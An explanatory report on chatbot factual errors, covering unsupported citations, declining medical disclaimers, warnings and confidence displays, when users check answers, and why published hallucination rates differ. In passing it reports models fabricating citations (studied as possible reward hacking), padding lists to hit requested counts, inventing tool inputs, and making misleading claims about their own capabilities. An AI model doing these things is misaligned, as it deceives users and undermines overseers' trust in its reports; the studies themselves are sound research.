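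The New York Times reported a less favourable result from tests by the AI company Oumi. More than half of the accurate summaries in Google's AI Overviews linked to websites that did not completely support them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*. Oumi ran the tests in October 2025, when Gemini 2 answered the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3 (The Deep View, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). Unsupported summaries were more common with the newer model. A Google spokesperson said the study "has serious holes".

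The two results could both be right, because one counts claims and the other counts whole answers. If each claim independently had an 11% chance of lacking support, an answer with six claims would be fully supported about 50% of the time ($0.89^6$). This is only a rough comparison, because real errors probably cluster in some answers and the studies used different questions.

Claims that cite videos are slower to check, because a viewer can't search speech the way a reader can search a web page. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found that between 1 in 25 and 1 in 5 claims lacked support in the cited video, depending on the subject and how strictly the researchers judged. Most of these unsupported claims added details that the video didn't confirm or overstated its conclusions, and they looked the same on screen as supported claims.

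In an audit of mental health answers, *Sources of Truth* (2026) found no citation in 7.3% of answers from consumer products and 19.8% of answers from the models that developers build into their own services. One of those models, GPT-5.4-mini, searched the web for only about half of its 380 requests. When it didn't search, its answers still averaged more than 1,300 characters. A missing citation can therefore be a useful warning if the reader notices it.

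### Documents, passages and explanations compared

An interface can link to a whole source document, show only the relevant passages, or have a model explain whether the document supports the answer. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared these options with 162 people, who judged 15 facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles. On average, 30% of the facts were wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third got an explanation written by a language model. The last column of the table is derived from the published acceptance and accuracy rates.

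| Supporting information | Time per correct judgement | Judgements correct | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% |
| Model's explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they caught very different numbers of errors. Participants given a model's explanation accepted about 98% of the right answers, which made up most of the set, and about 60% of the wrong ones. Those given retrieved passages took 28% less time than those given the full article and accepted slightly fewer wrong answers, but they also rejected more right ones, about 16% compared with 9%. Participants judged lists and summaries, which draw on several parts of an article, significantly better with the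 full text than with the explanation.

The explanations in this experiment were unusually misleading. Participants believed that a different AI was checking the answer, but the researchers had instructed the model to justify whatever answer it was given. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. A model that tried to find errors might have helped participants more. The experiment is more like the ordinary case in which a chatbot defends its own answer than one in which a second model checks it.

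Explanations can also draw attention away from the evidence. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) found that people assessing an AI fact-checker's verdicts used the underlying evidence less often when they were also given a written explanation, though they returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed.

A more detailed display doesn't necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an AI answer to evidence in scientific papers and marks claims without support. The 26 researchers who tried it trusted the AI less than when they had ordinary citations, but they relied on the AI just as much when editing text it had written. They found the display cluttered and were working under time pressure.

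### Have medical disclaimers disappeared?

A disclaimer warns readers about the system as a whole, but chatbots now include one in far fewer medical answers than they used to. For *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to successive models from five companies and looked for explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. The rate fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 0.97% for the 2025 models.

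The starting point is based on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose disclaimer rate ranged from 81% on mental health to 0.3% on medication safety. Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers on medical images fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the 1.05% figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and the four 2025 models average about 10%.

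The count also excluded advice to see a doctor, which remained very common. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, collected 908 answers to real patients' questions from four models in July 2025. Of these answers, 97% indicated that the patient should consult a professional, with stronger advice for more urgent cases. Grok 3, which was in both studies, never included a disclaimer in the first, but 89% of its answers in the second explicitly told the patient to see a professional. Such advice is about the patient's condition, however, and is not a warning that the answer may be false.

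Other studies found disclaimers in many answers from recent models. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about back pain, found them in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers about images. ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet included one in every text answer and in none of the image answers. *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* found disclaimers in 96.9% of GPT-4o's answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues had found none in answers about mammograms from a late-2024 version of the same model. The rate depends on the prompt, the model version and what researchers count as a disclaimer, so one study's finding that disclaimers had nearly disappeared may not hold in general.

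A disclaimer may be a poor guide to whether the answer beside it is safe. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* found almost no correlation between how often DeepSeek R1's answers about an eye emergency were potentially harmful and how often they carried a disclaimer. A disclaimer that appears under every answer does not help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

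### Three warnings tested

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a standing disclaimer against two more elaborate warnings. They gave 400 people two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT) and two photographs of jars whose beans they had to count by estimation. Participants answered each question on their own, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms:

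- ordinary advice, with an answer and an explanation
- the same advice with a reminder to verify it
- the same advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink
- an argument for the answer that never stated it, so that participants had to work it out.

The table covers the LSAT cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice.

| Display | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Time spent on the advice |
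|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | baseline |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | close to baseline |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | significantly longer |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | longest |

Only the disclaimer made people more selective, measured by the ratio of right advice followed to wrong advice followed. Withholding the answer and highlighting both significantly reduced overreliance. People also followed less of the right advice, but that drop wasn't statistically significant, so part of it may be chance.

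On the bean task, no display made people significantly more selective about which advice they followed. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, withholding the answer reduced reliance on bad advice from 85% to 57% and on good advice from 91% to 67%. It also nearly doubled the time people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt.

Highlighting may have failed because it marked uncertainty about words rather than facts. The colours showed which words the model had given a low probability. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit equally well, and a false date can have a high one. Participants who saw the highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful.

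The disclaimer's success is encouraging because a disclaimer is so easy to add, but the evidence is limited. It worked on one of two tasks, in a session of about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. They also deliberately avoided questions whose answers people either know or don't. Someone reminded to verify an LSAT argument can find the flaw by rereading the question, but can't check a birthday that way.

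### When a cautious display helps

Whether it is worth reducing reliance on right and wrong answers alike depends on how often the system is right and how much harm its errors do. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers that conflict with what the user first thought, and 800 of them are right. At the LSAT rates, a user with the ordinary display accepts 528 right answers and 112 wrong ones. With highlighting, the user accepts 416 right answers and 76 wrong ones, which is 112 fewer right answers and 36 fewer wrong ones.

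If each accepted right answer counts as a gain of 1, each accepted wrong answer as a loss of $L$, and each rejected answer as zero, the ordinary display scores $528-112L$ and the highlighted one scores $416-76L$. Highlighting leaves the user better off when $36L > 112$, that is, when accepting a wrong answer does more than 3.1 times as much harm as accepting a right answer does good.

| Right answers per 1,000 | Right answers lost | Wrong answers avoided | Highlighting helps if $L$ exceeds |
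|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 70 | 90 | 0.8 |
| 800 | 112 | 36 | 3.1 |
| 950 | 133 | 9 | 14.8 |

The same display becomes harder to justify as the system improves, because it has fewer errors to prevent and more right answers to lose. It might still make sense for drug doses, where one error can outweigh many useful answers, but probably not for film trivia. The calculation leaves out the extra reading time and assumes that people would behave the same way with a more accurate system, although the advice in the LSAT task was right only half the time.

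The disclaimer avoids this trade-off if its LSAT results hold. If 800 of 1,000 answers were right, the user would accept 40 more right answers and 24 fewer wrong ones, and so would be better off however much harm an error did. But the increase in right answers accepted was not statistically significant, and without it the user would benefit only from accepting fewer wrong ones.

### When the displayed confidence is wrong

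Instead of giving a general warning, an interface can say how likely each answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by having the models say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer. Readers were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy, and readers were better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

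But the participants did not answer the multiple-choice questions any more accurately. Most knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. Across the multiple-choice experiments, when they replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A warning about a doubtful answer is more useful to people who can check the answer or do without it, and these participants could do neither.

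Researchers disagree about how far better displays can help readers notice errors. Steyvers and colleagues see a communication problem, because the models had information about their errors that readers never received. One objection is that this information is often missing where readers need it most. For example, the larger model that He and colleagues trained met its confidence targets in mathematics but not on obscure facts. Readers rely on stated confidence whether or not it is justified, so labeling a false birthday "sure" could do more damage than giving no confidence at all.

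Showing users evidence partly avoids this problem. The passages in Irons and colleagues' experiment came from a keyword search, so they could expose an error even when nothing in the model signaled it. This works only if a relevant document exists and the system finds it.

A company could also adjust the displayed confidence to match the model's past accuracy. Suppose the interface shows 90% confidence for many answers about obscure facts, but only about half of them are right. It could show 50% instead, which would be accurate on average. But the same 50% would appear beside right and wrong answers, so the reader would still have to check each one.

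## How people ask questions and when they check the answers

How users ask questions affects how many false answers they get, and those answers do less damage if users check them. Both matter even with a good model, because a small change in wording can lead it to make up an answer when it would otherwise have declined to give one.

### Questions that contain a mistake

Asking what PGGB stands for assumes that it stands for something, which it does. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested models on questions where such an assumption is false. They made more than 60,000 terms and names, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and the "Delta Air train crash", by recombining parts of real ones, and threw out any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents.

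On a subset of these terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to abstain only 6% of the time when asked whether the term existed, but 42% of the time when asked what it meant. Questions about dates (14%) and places (27%) fell in between, perhaps because they leave less room for a plausible answer. If someone doubts that a term is real, it therefore helps to ask first whether it exists. Web search also helps, because a search for an invented term often finds nothing. It may help less with rare but real terms, because the model can misread the few pages it finds.

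Ordinary questions often rest on mistaken assumptions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses a set of real questions from Reddit, about a quarter of which have a false premise. Models answered these as fluently as they answered sound questions, and didn't do much better when asked directly whether the premise was true.

A made-up detail in the question can also hide a gap that the model would otherwise report. In an example from *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), a model had to calculate how much Jones made from selling 14 items, but the original problem didn't give the price. When the question added only that Jones was born in Ohio, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total. When the question added a made-up price of $3 per item, the model answered $42. Using that price is reasonable if the user is posing a hypothetical. But on questions about a passage, models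 sometimes claimed that the passage contained the made-up detail, which is a hallucination even if the user is posing a hypothetical.

Leading questions have a similar effect. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into prompts with five strengths of presupposition, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. Reasoning models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims on average, and 37% to 70% at the strongest level. However, the prompts at the two strongest levels are requests for a piece of writing, so some of the increase may come from models following instructions, as with NewsGuard's malicious prompts.

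In *Phare* (2025), Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues at Giskard, a company that tests AI systems, measured the effect of the user's tone alone. Ten of 17 models were significantly worse at refuting a false claim, by up to 15%, when the user opened with a phrase such as "I firmly believe that" rather than "Could it be true that". The models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

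### References to order

Chatbots rarely invent references unless someone asks for sources. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten commercial models questions without requesting sources and found no formal citations in 3,030 replies.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared three prompts on nine post-trained open models. The models fabricated citations in 39.5% of answers to a neutral prompt, 47.1% when the prompt demanded a longer answer, and 68.9% when it asked for citations. Length therefore explains only part of the increase. More conservative scoring reduced the estimated difference between the last two prompts to about 13 percentage points. A third of the 900 questions had no correct citation to give, so these rates are higher than a typical user would see.

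All ten models Naser tested fabricated more references when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, probably because recent papers appear less often in the training text. The overall rates were 74% for recent work and 55% for seminal work, but these are hard to reconcile with the rates for individual models in the same paper, which run from 11% to 57%, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size.

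Users often ask for a set number of references, and models supply that number whether or not they can produce enough real ones. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked models without web access for exactly five references on each of 144 topics. An automatic check confirmed 38% of Claude Sonnet's references and 24% of GPT-4o's. When the prompt also limited the years of publication, these figures fell to 12% and 2%. Both models still returned five references, nearly all with dates in the requested range.

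Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the number on its own, so their results don't show how much of the problem it caused. *Padding to k* (Barali and Paudel, 2026) did vary it on its own, but in a different task, where eight open models extracted items from 558 documents. When the documents held fewer items than requested, stating a minimum number raised the share of lists with too many entries from 34.5% to 55.4%. For example, a model that had to list at least three requests from an email containing only one gave "Thanks, Alan" as the third.

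Most of the padding was real text copied from the document, so a check that each entry occurred in the source would miss much of it. Adding a line saying that fewer items were fine removed the effect on average, but the models then left out more true items. Sending a list back because it was too short greatly increased padding, from 10% to 69% with one model.

### Short replies and missing details

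Instructions to be brief can also lead to errors. Le Jeune and colleagues asked models questions drawn partly from satire, such as which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. When told to answer briefly, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting the false story, by up to 20%. Correcting a false premise takes a sentence or two, which is longer than the one word needed to name a country. But asking for long answers isn't a good general solution, since Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made readers more confident without helping them spot errors.

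Le Jeune and colleagues had models fill in the settings for tools such as a restaurant finder. Accuracy fell most when the user left out a required detail, because models tended to make it up instead of asking. Models also invented values when they had to convert what the user had said. In one example, the user wanted restaurants near Kumbo, a town in Cameroon. The tool needed map coordinates, and the model supplied a point roughly 260 kilometres from the town. A user who saw only the list of restaurants would have had no obvious sign that the search location was wrong.

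### When a check is worth the effort

Better questions reduce errors but don't eliminate them, so users still have to decide which answers to check. A simple rule is to check when

$$p \times d \times H > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance, as the user sees it, that the answer is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would find the error, $H$ is the harm of acting on the error, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Suppose that the user puts the chance of an error at 10%, and that a two-minute check finds 90% of errors. Checking is worthwhile if acting on a wrong answer would waste more than about 22 minutes (2 ÷ 0.09). If the user puts the chance of an error at 1%, the harm has to exceed 222 minutes, or nearly four hours.

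The rule doesn't account for checks that lead users to reject correct answers, as sometimes happened in Irons and colleagues' experiment. It also depends on how likely the user thinks an error is, which may be far from the actual likelihood.

If users check less as a model improves, just as many errors can get through. For example, if 20 of every 100 answers are wrong and users check every answer, catching 90% of the errors, 2 errors get through. If the model improves until only 2 answers in 100 are wrong and users stop checking, 2 errors still get through. This example is hypothetical and doesn't show what users actually do.

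The table uses the same 90% success rate for checks and varies how often users make them.

| Wrong answers per 100 | Share of answers checked | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 2 | 100% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0% | 2.0 |

Users who stop checking at an error rate of 2% are no worse off than they were at the start, and they save 100 checks. Stopping too early, as in the third row, is dangerous because more errors get through than when the model's error rate was four times as high.

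### Who checks, and what they find

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which answers 199 people chose to check. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on three of them. One question asked which individual man-eating animal had killed the most people. The right answer was a tigress from Champawat in India, but the chatbot sometimes answered "Anopheles mosquito". Participants could consult any source, and a browser extension logged the pages they opened.

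Checking was mainly a matter of habit. 82 people opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, while 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots were much less likely to open such pages, and people who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were somewhat more likely to. The second result fits the rule above, since a harder question means a higher perceived chance of error. But whether the chatbot was actually wrong made no detectable difference to whether people checked.

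Participants' sense of difficulty was also a poor guide to which answers to accept, because it made them more likely to reject the chatbot's answer whether it was right or wrong.

The checks found few errors, so $d$ in the rule was low. When the chatbot was wrong, people who opened more web pages were not significantly more likely to choose the right answer. This is probably partly because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources disagree. For example, researchers reported in 2001 that bottlenose dolphins could recognise themselves in a mirror, but a 2006 study of elephants became better known, and many pages wrongly call it the first. Participants had also seen the chatbot's answer first, and may have stopped as soon as they found one page that agreed with it.

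In five experiments by Aslett and colleagues (2024), cited by Yazan and colleagues, searching online to evaluate false or misleading news articles made people 18–22% more likely to rate them as true.

Yazan and colleagues recommend checking a chatbot's answers with a second AI tool, but their data support this only weakly. Participants who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but the same person did no better on questions where they used such tools more than usual, so the difference may lie in the kind of person who uses them. The benefit appeared when the chatbot was right, where a second tool could confirm its answer. Consulting other AI tools did not significantly improve accuracy when the chatbot was wrong.

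Agreement between models is more informative for references. Naser found that when at least three models named the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time. Even a real work may not support the claim it is cited for.

People very rarely checked an answer by opening the sources it cited. Yazan and colleagues told the chatbot to always provide links, but only 1% of the non-AI pages that participants opened came from those links. Most people who wanted to check ran a search instead, which a button on the page made easy. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a link either. A citation may therefore make an answer look more reliable to many people who never read the cited page.

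Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) studied people who researched consumer products with either an AI search tool or a conventional search engine. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people using AI search made fewer queries and were more satisfied, but they tended to accept the first answer they received, even on difficult tasks where accuracy was low.

### Warmth, expertise and time

Half of Yazan and colleagues' participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same information as the neutral version but opened with "Amazing question!" and added emojis. The warm style didn't change how often people checked the answers. But when the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant would agree with it were about twice as high with the warm version, after adjusting for other differences between participants. Warmth had no significant effect on overall accuracy. Only seven participants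 mentioned warmth when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, and four of them saw it as a bad sign.

Participants who said they were familiar with a question's topic accepted more wrong answers. They rated their own familiarity, so the ratings may partly reflect overconfidence. By contrast, participants who better understood AI terms were more likely to find the right answer when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often. They may have been better at judging what they found.

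Habit and lack of time discourage people from checking answers. Frequent chatbot users also trusted chatbots more, and one participant wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it". In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue that people tend to accept an answer when evaluating it would take more time or attention than they have. Time pressure may also explain why the researchers who tried PaperTrail kept relying on an AI even though they trusted it less.

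### Do people stop looking when errors are rare?

Research on other kinds of monitoring suggests that rare errors are harder to notice. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target object missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. People caught fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Researchers call this complacency, and it is a plausible risk for anyone who reads hundreds of correct chatbot answers in a row.

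The participants in these experiments were watching for visible signals, though, and a false date in a chatbot's reply looks the same as a true one, so even a fully alert user can miss it. How often users decide to look something up is more relevant, and the studies of language models described so far don't show how often they do this when errors are rare. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot was wrong half the time, as were the systems that Kim and colleagues and Palod and colleagues tested. A direct test would give different groups chatbots with error rates of, say, 20%, 5% and 1%, let people use them for several weeks, and count both the checks and the errors users missed.

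Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 reported AI incidents and found that cases of people relying on AI without adequate checks made up a sustained share over the past decade. This is some indirect evidence that people have not adapted well to the systems they use, since one might expect the share to fall if they had. But reports depend on what journalists notice, and the incidents include many systems other than chatbots.

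People may also adapt badly because they learn a chatbot's error rate mostly from the errors they find. If 20% of its answers are wrong, someone who checks half of them and catches 90% of the errors in that half will find errors in only 9% of all answers. Someone who never checks may see almost none, unless an error causes trouble later. Checking less therefore makes a system seem more accurate, which makes checking seem less necessary.

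### The case for not checking

It is often reasonable not to check a chatbot's answers. Someone who asks for a film recommendation or ideas for a birthday party loses little if a detail is wrong, so under the rule the answer isn't worth checking. Checking everything would also be impractical and would leave little reason to use a chatbot. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking.

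People can also check less without doing worse. In a study by Kaiser and colleagues (2025), which Yazan and colleagues summarise, people who used ChatGPT to choose between several options visited fewer websites than people who used Google, but their choices were no worse. But in a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people with access to AI checked other sources less and answered medical questions less accurately than people without it. The outcome presumably depends on how good the AI's answers are.

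People can also check too much. The 82 people who opened web pages for every question in Yazan and colleagues' experiment spent time confirming correct answers, and distrust led some participants to reject correct ones. Ibrahim and colleagues describe underreliance, the opposite of trusting a system too much, as a recognised problem in research on automation.

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that calculators are highly reliable at a narrow task, whereas language models are not yet reliable across the many tasks people give them. They are responding to optimists who compare chatbots with calculators, which hardly anybody checks. The variation in reliability between tasks matters as much as the average, because experience helps people adapt only if it covers the kind of question they are asking now. Suppose a chatbot is wrong in 2% of everyday answers but invents 30% of the references it gives.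 A user who judged it by its everyday answers would underestimate the risk for references by a factor of 15.

### What training, reminders and delays achieve

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions*, showed people either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. In an experiment with 604 people, those who had learned how the machine produces text relied less on answers that contradicted themselves. This is useful, but a careful reader can find a contradiction without outside help. If a model invents a birthday that fits the rest of its reply, the reader can't detect the error from the reply alone.

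Reminders have a mixed record, since the disclaimer that Bo and colleagues tested helped on only one of two tasks. Delays and other deliberate obstacles can reduce overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several with a simulated AI that gave advice about food. Some participants had to make their own decision before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to request it. Taken together, these designs led people to accept wrong advice less often than simply showing it with an explanation did, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by user ratings would have a reason to remove such features.

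Another approach is to make checking easier, so that it is worthwhile even when errors are rare. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) introduces a small program that tests whether a cited web address works and, if it doesn't, whether an internet archive has ever recorded it. Dead links are common enough to justify this. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46 links per question, of which 8.5% were dead, or about four per answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 11, of which 4.2% were dead, so a longer list of sources did not mean more reliable ones.

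When Rao and colleagues let the models use the program to correct their own answers, the share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, kept producing links that the program had already rejected. Paywalls, blocked access or similar obstacles left between 10% and 20% of the links uncertain. A working link shows only that a page exists, so somebody still has to read the page to check whether it supports the answer.

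## Why test scores do not predict error rates in use

To decide which answers to check, a user needs some idea of how often the system is wrong. Companies and researchers publish error rates but count different things and use different questions. GPT-5's reasoning model, for example, was wrong less than 1% of the time on one test and 40% on another.

### False claims and flawed answers

The claim error rate is the share of individual factual claims that are false. The response error rate is the share of whole answers that contain at least one false claim. It is usually the higher of the two, because one answer can make many claims. If an answer makes $n$ claims, and each has an independent probability $p$ of being false, then

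$$P(\text{at least one false claim}) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1% of claims are false, an answer with eight claims has about an 8% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance ($1-0.99^{30}$).

Real errors are not independent. A model that confuses two people with the same name will probably get the birthplace, the employer and the publications wrong together. For answers of 30 claims each, a 1% claim error rate could produce a response error rate anywhere from 1%, if every answer with an error is entirely false, to 30%, if no answer contains more than one false claim. The 26% figure, which assumes independence, is near the top of that range.

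Whether errors are counted per claim or per answer also changes how large an improvement looks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but that its full responses were 18% less likely to contain any errors. The second figure can be smaller because many answers that had two or three errors still have one. For example, if answers contain 30 independent claims and the share of false claims falls by a third, from 5% to 3.3%, the share of answers with an error falls from 79% to 64%, a reduction of 19%.

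### One model, several error rates

OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning model in several ways before its release in August 2025. LongFact requires detailed answers about particular concepts or objects, FActScore requires biographies of notable people, and SimpleQA consists of short, obscure questions.

| Questions | Web search | What OpenAI counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, concepts | On | False claims | 0.7% |
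| LongFact, objects | On | False claims | 0.8% |
| FActScore | On | False claims | 1.0% |
| Prompts like those of ChatGPT users | On | Claims with a minor or major error | 4.5% |
| Prompts like those of ChatGPT users | On | Responses with a major error | 4.8% |
| SimpleQA | Off | Wrong answers | 40% |

The chart with the 4.5% figure is titled "Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic", but in the text OpenAI describes the prompts as "representative of" production conversations. The models answered these prompts in a test, and a grading model with web access checked the answers for errors. The figure is therefore an estimate of what users would see, not a count of errors they received.

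The two error rates for these prompts are almost the same, but 4.5% is a share of claims and 4.8% is a share of responses. The model made an average of 7.2 correct claims per response, so a claim error rate of 4.5% implies about one false claim for every three responses. If those errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one. The published 4.8% is much lower because it leaves out responses with only minor errors, and perhaps also because errors cluster in the same responses. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses with an error of any size.

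OpenAI's results for other models show how much the choice of model mattered:

| Model | False claims | Responses with a major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5, fast | 9.6% | 11.6% |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% |

GPT-5's fast model, which handled most free users' messages, made false claims roughly twice as often as the reasoning model. A reader who saw only the reasoning model's results would have underestimated how often most people were getting errors.

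The public tests also exaggerated the improvement from o3 to GPT-5. In OpenAI's chart of those tests, o3's claim error rate was around 5%, about six times GPT-5's. On prompts like those of ChatGPT users, o3's rate was less than three times GPT-5's. So no fixed multiplier converts a score on a public test into an error rate in use. Many of the things users ask about are not well documented, unlike the notable people in the public tests. The grading also differed, because on the public tests o3 itself listed the claims and marked each one true, false or unsure.

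### How far to trust the grader

People who independently assessed claims from the production-like test agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to identify more real errors than the people did. That is some reassurance, but a 25% disagreement rate is large compared with an error rate of 4.5%.

A grader can miss false claims and can also reject true ones. If the true error rate is $e$, the grader misses a share $m$ of the false claims, and it wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the true ones, then

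$$\text{measured rate} = e(1-m)+(1-e)f.$$

Suppose the grader misses 30% of false claims and rejects 2% of true ones. A model with a true error rate of 5% would then have a measured rate of 5.4%, and one with a true rate of 1% would have a measured rate of 2.7%. The second model makes one-fifth as many errors as the first but appears to make about half as many. As models improve, the grader's mistakes make up more of the measured rate. The test can still rank models correctly even when its percentages are wrong.

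### Newer models are harder to compare

OpenAI repeated the production-like test for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes the new model as on par with its predecessors or slightly better. Lyubimova gives the rates from the card's charts in a news item. GPT-5.2's reasoning model made false claims 0.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the original GPT-5 reasoning model. The share of responses containing a major error was 5.8% for GPT-5.2's reasoning model and 7.3% for the original.

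Four months earlier, OpenAI had published error rates of 4.5% and 4.8% for the same GPT-5 model. Over those four months, the published claim error rate fell by three quarters while the response error rate rose by half. An update to the model is unlikely to have caused both changes. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it divided answers into claims. For example, dividing answers more finely would add many easy claims and lower the claim error rate without making any answer more accurate.

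*GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post that cites Mashable, gives another set of hallucination rates for the same models, 10.9% for GPT-5.2 and 16.8% for GPT-5. It adds that GPT-5.2's rate was lower with web browsing, but does not state what the rates are percentages of. They may be the shares of responses with a major error when search was off. If so, and if Lyubimova's figures are for search on, search roughly halved the rate for both models.

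OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) report hallucination results only for conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, made slightly fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.5, and Astra made substantially fewer than Sol. OpenAI warns that error rates are much higher there than in production.

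Such a test also tends to make the newer model look better than it is. Suppose that an older model A and a newer model B each give wrong answers to 5% of all prompts, but not to the same ones. If the test consists of prompts that A's users flagged, A will fail most of them and B only about 5%. B would look far more accurate, although its own users would find just as many errors. Flagged conversations can't show how often an ordinary user will encounter an error, but they are useful for checking whether a company has fixed known failures. That is why OpenAI also counts how often a new model repeats the specific error that the user reported.

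OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol on an "internal hallucination benchmark". The benchmark is in the alignment section, which describes a test of misleading claims that a model makes about its own capabilities and says that Astra makes them a third as often as Sol. The percentages have about the same ratio, so they probably come from that test and don't measure errors about the outside world. If so, comparing Astra's 4.2% with GPT-5's 4.5% would not show how much had changed in a year.

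Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of the announcement to show that Astra's rate also changed after publication, from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model version, the software around it and the test run. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card gave "barely any details" about this benchmark and omitted even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can work out how much of the change could be chance.

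OpenAI's table gives no score on this benchmark for any Claude or Gemini model. AA-Omniscience compares models from different companies, but it uses hard questions with search off, so its scores can't stand in for the missing error rates in production.

### Errors in real conversations

Researchers outside the companies can study conversations that users have agreed to share. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) examined 400 conversations from April to August 2023, each with two questions and two answers. Annotators found hallucinations in 251 of the 800 answers, or 31.4%. The rate was 60% on mathematics and number problems.

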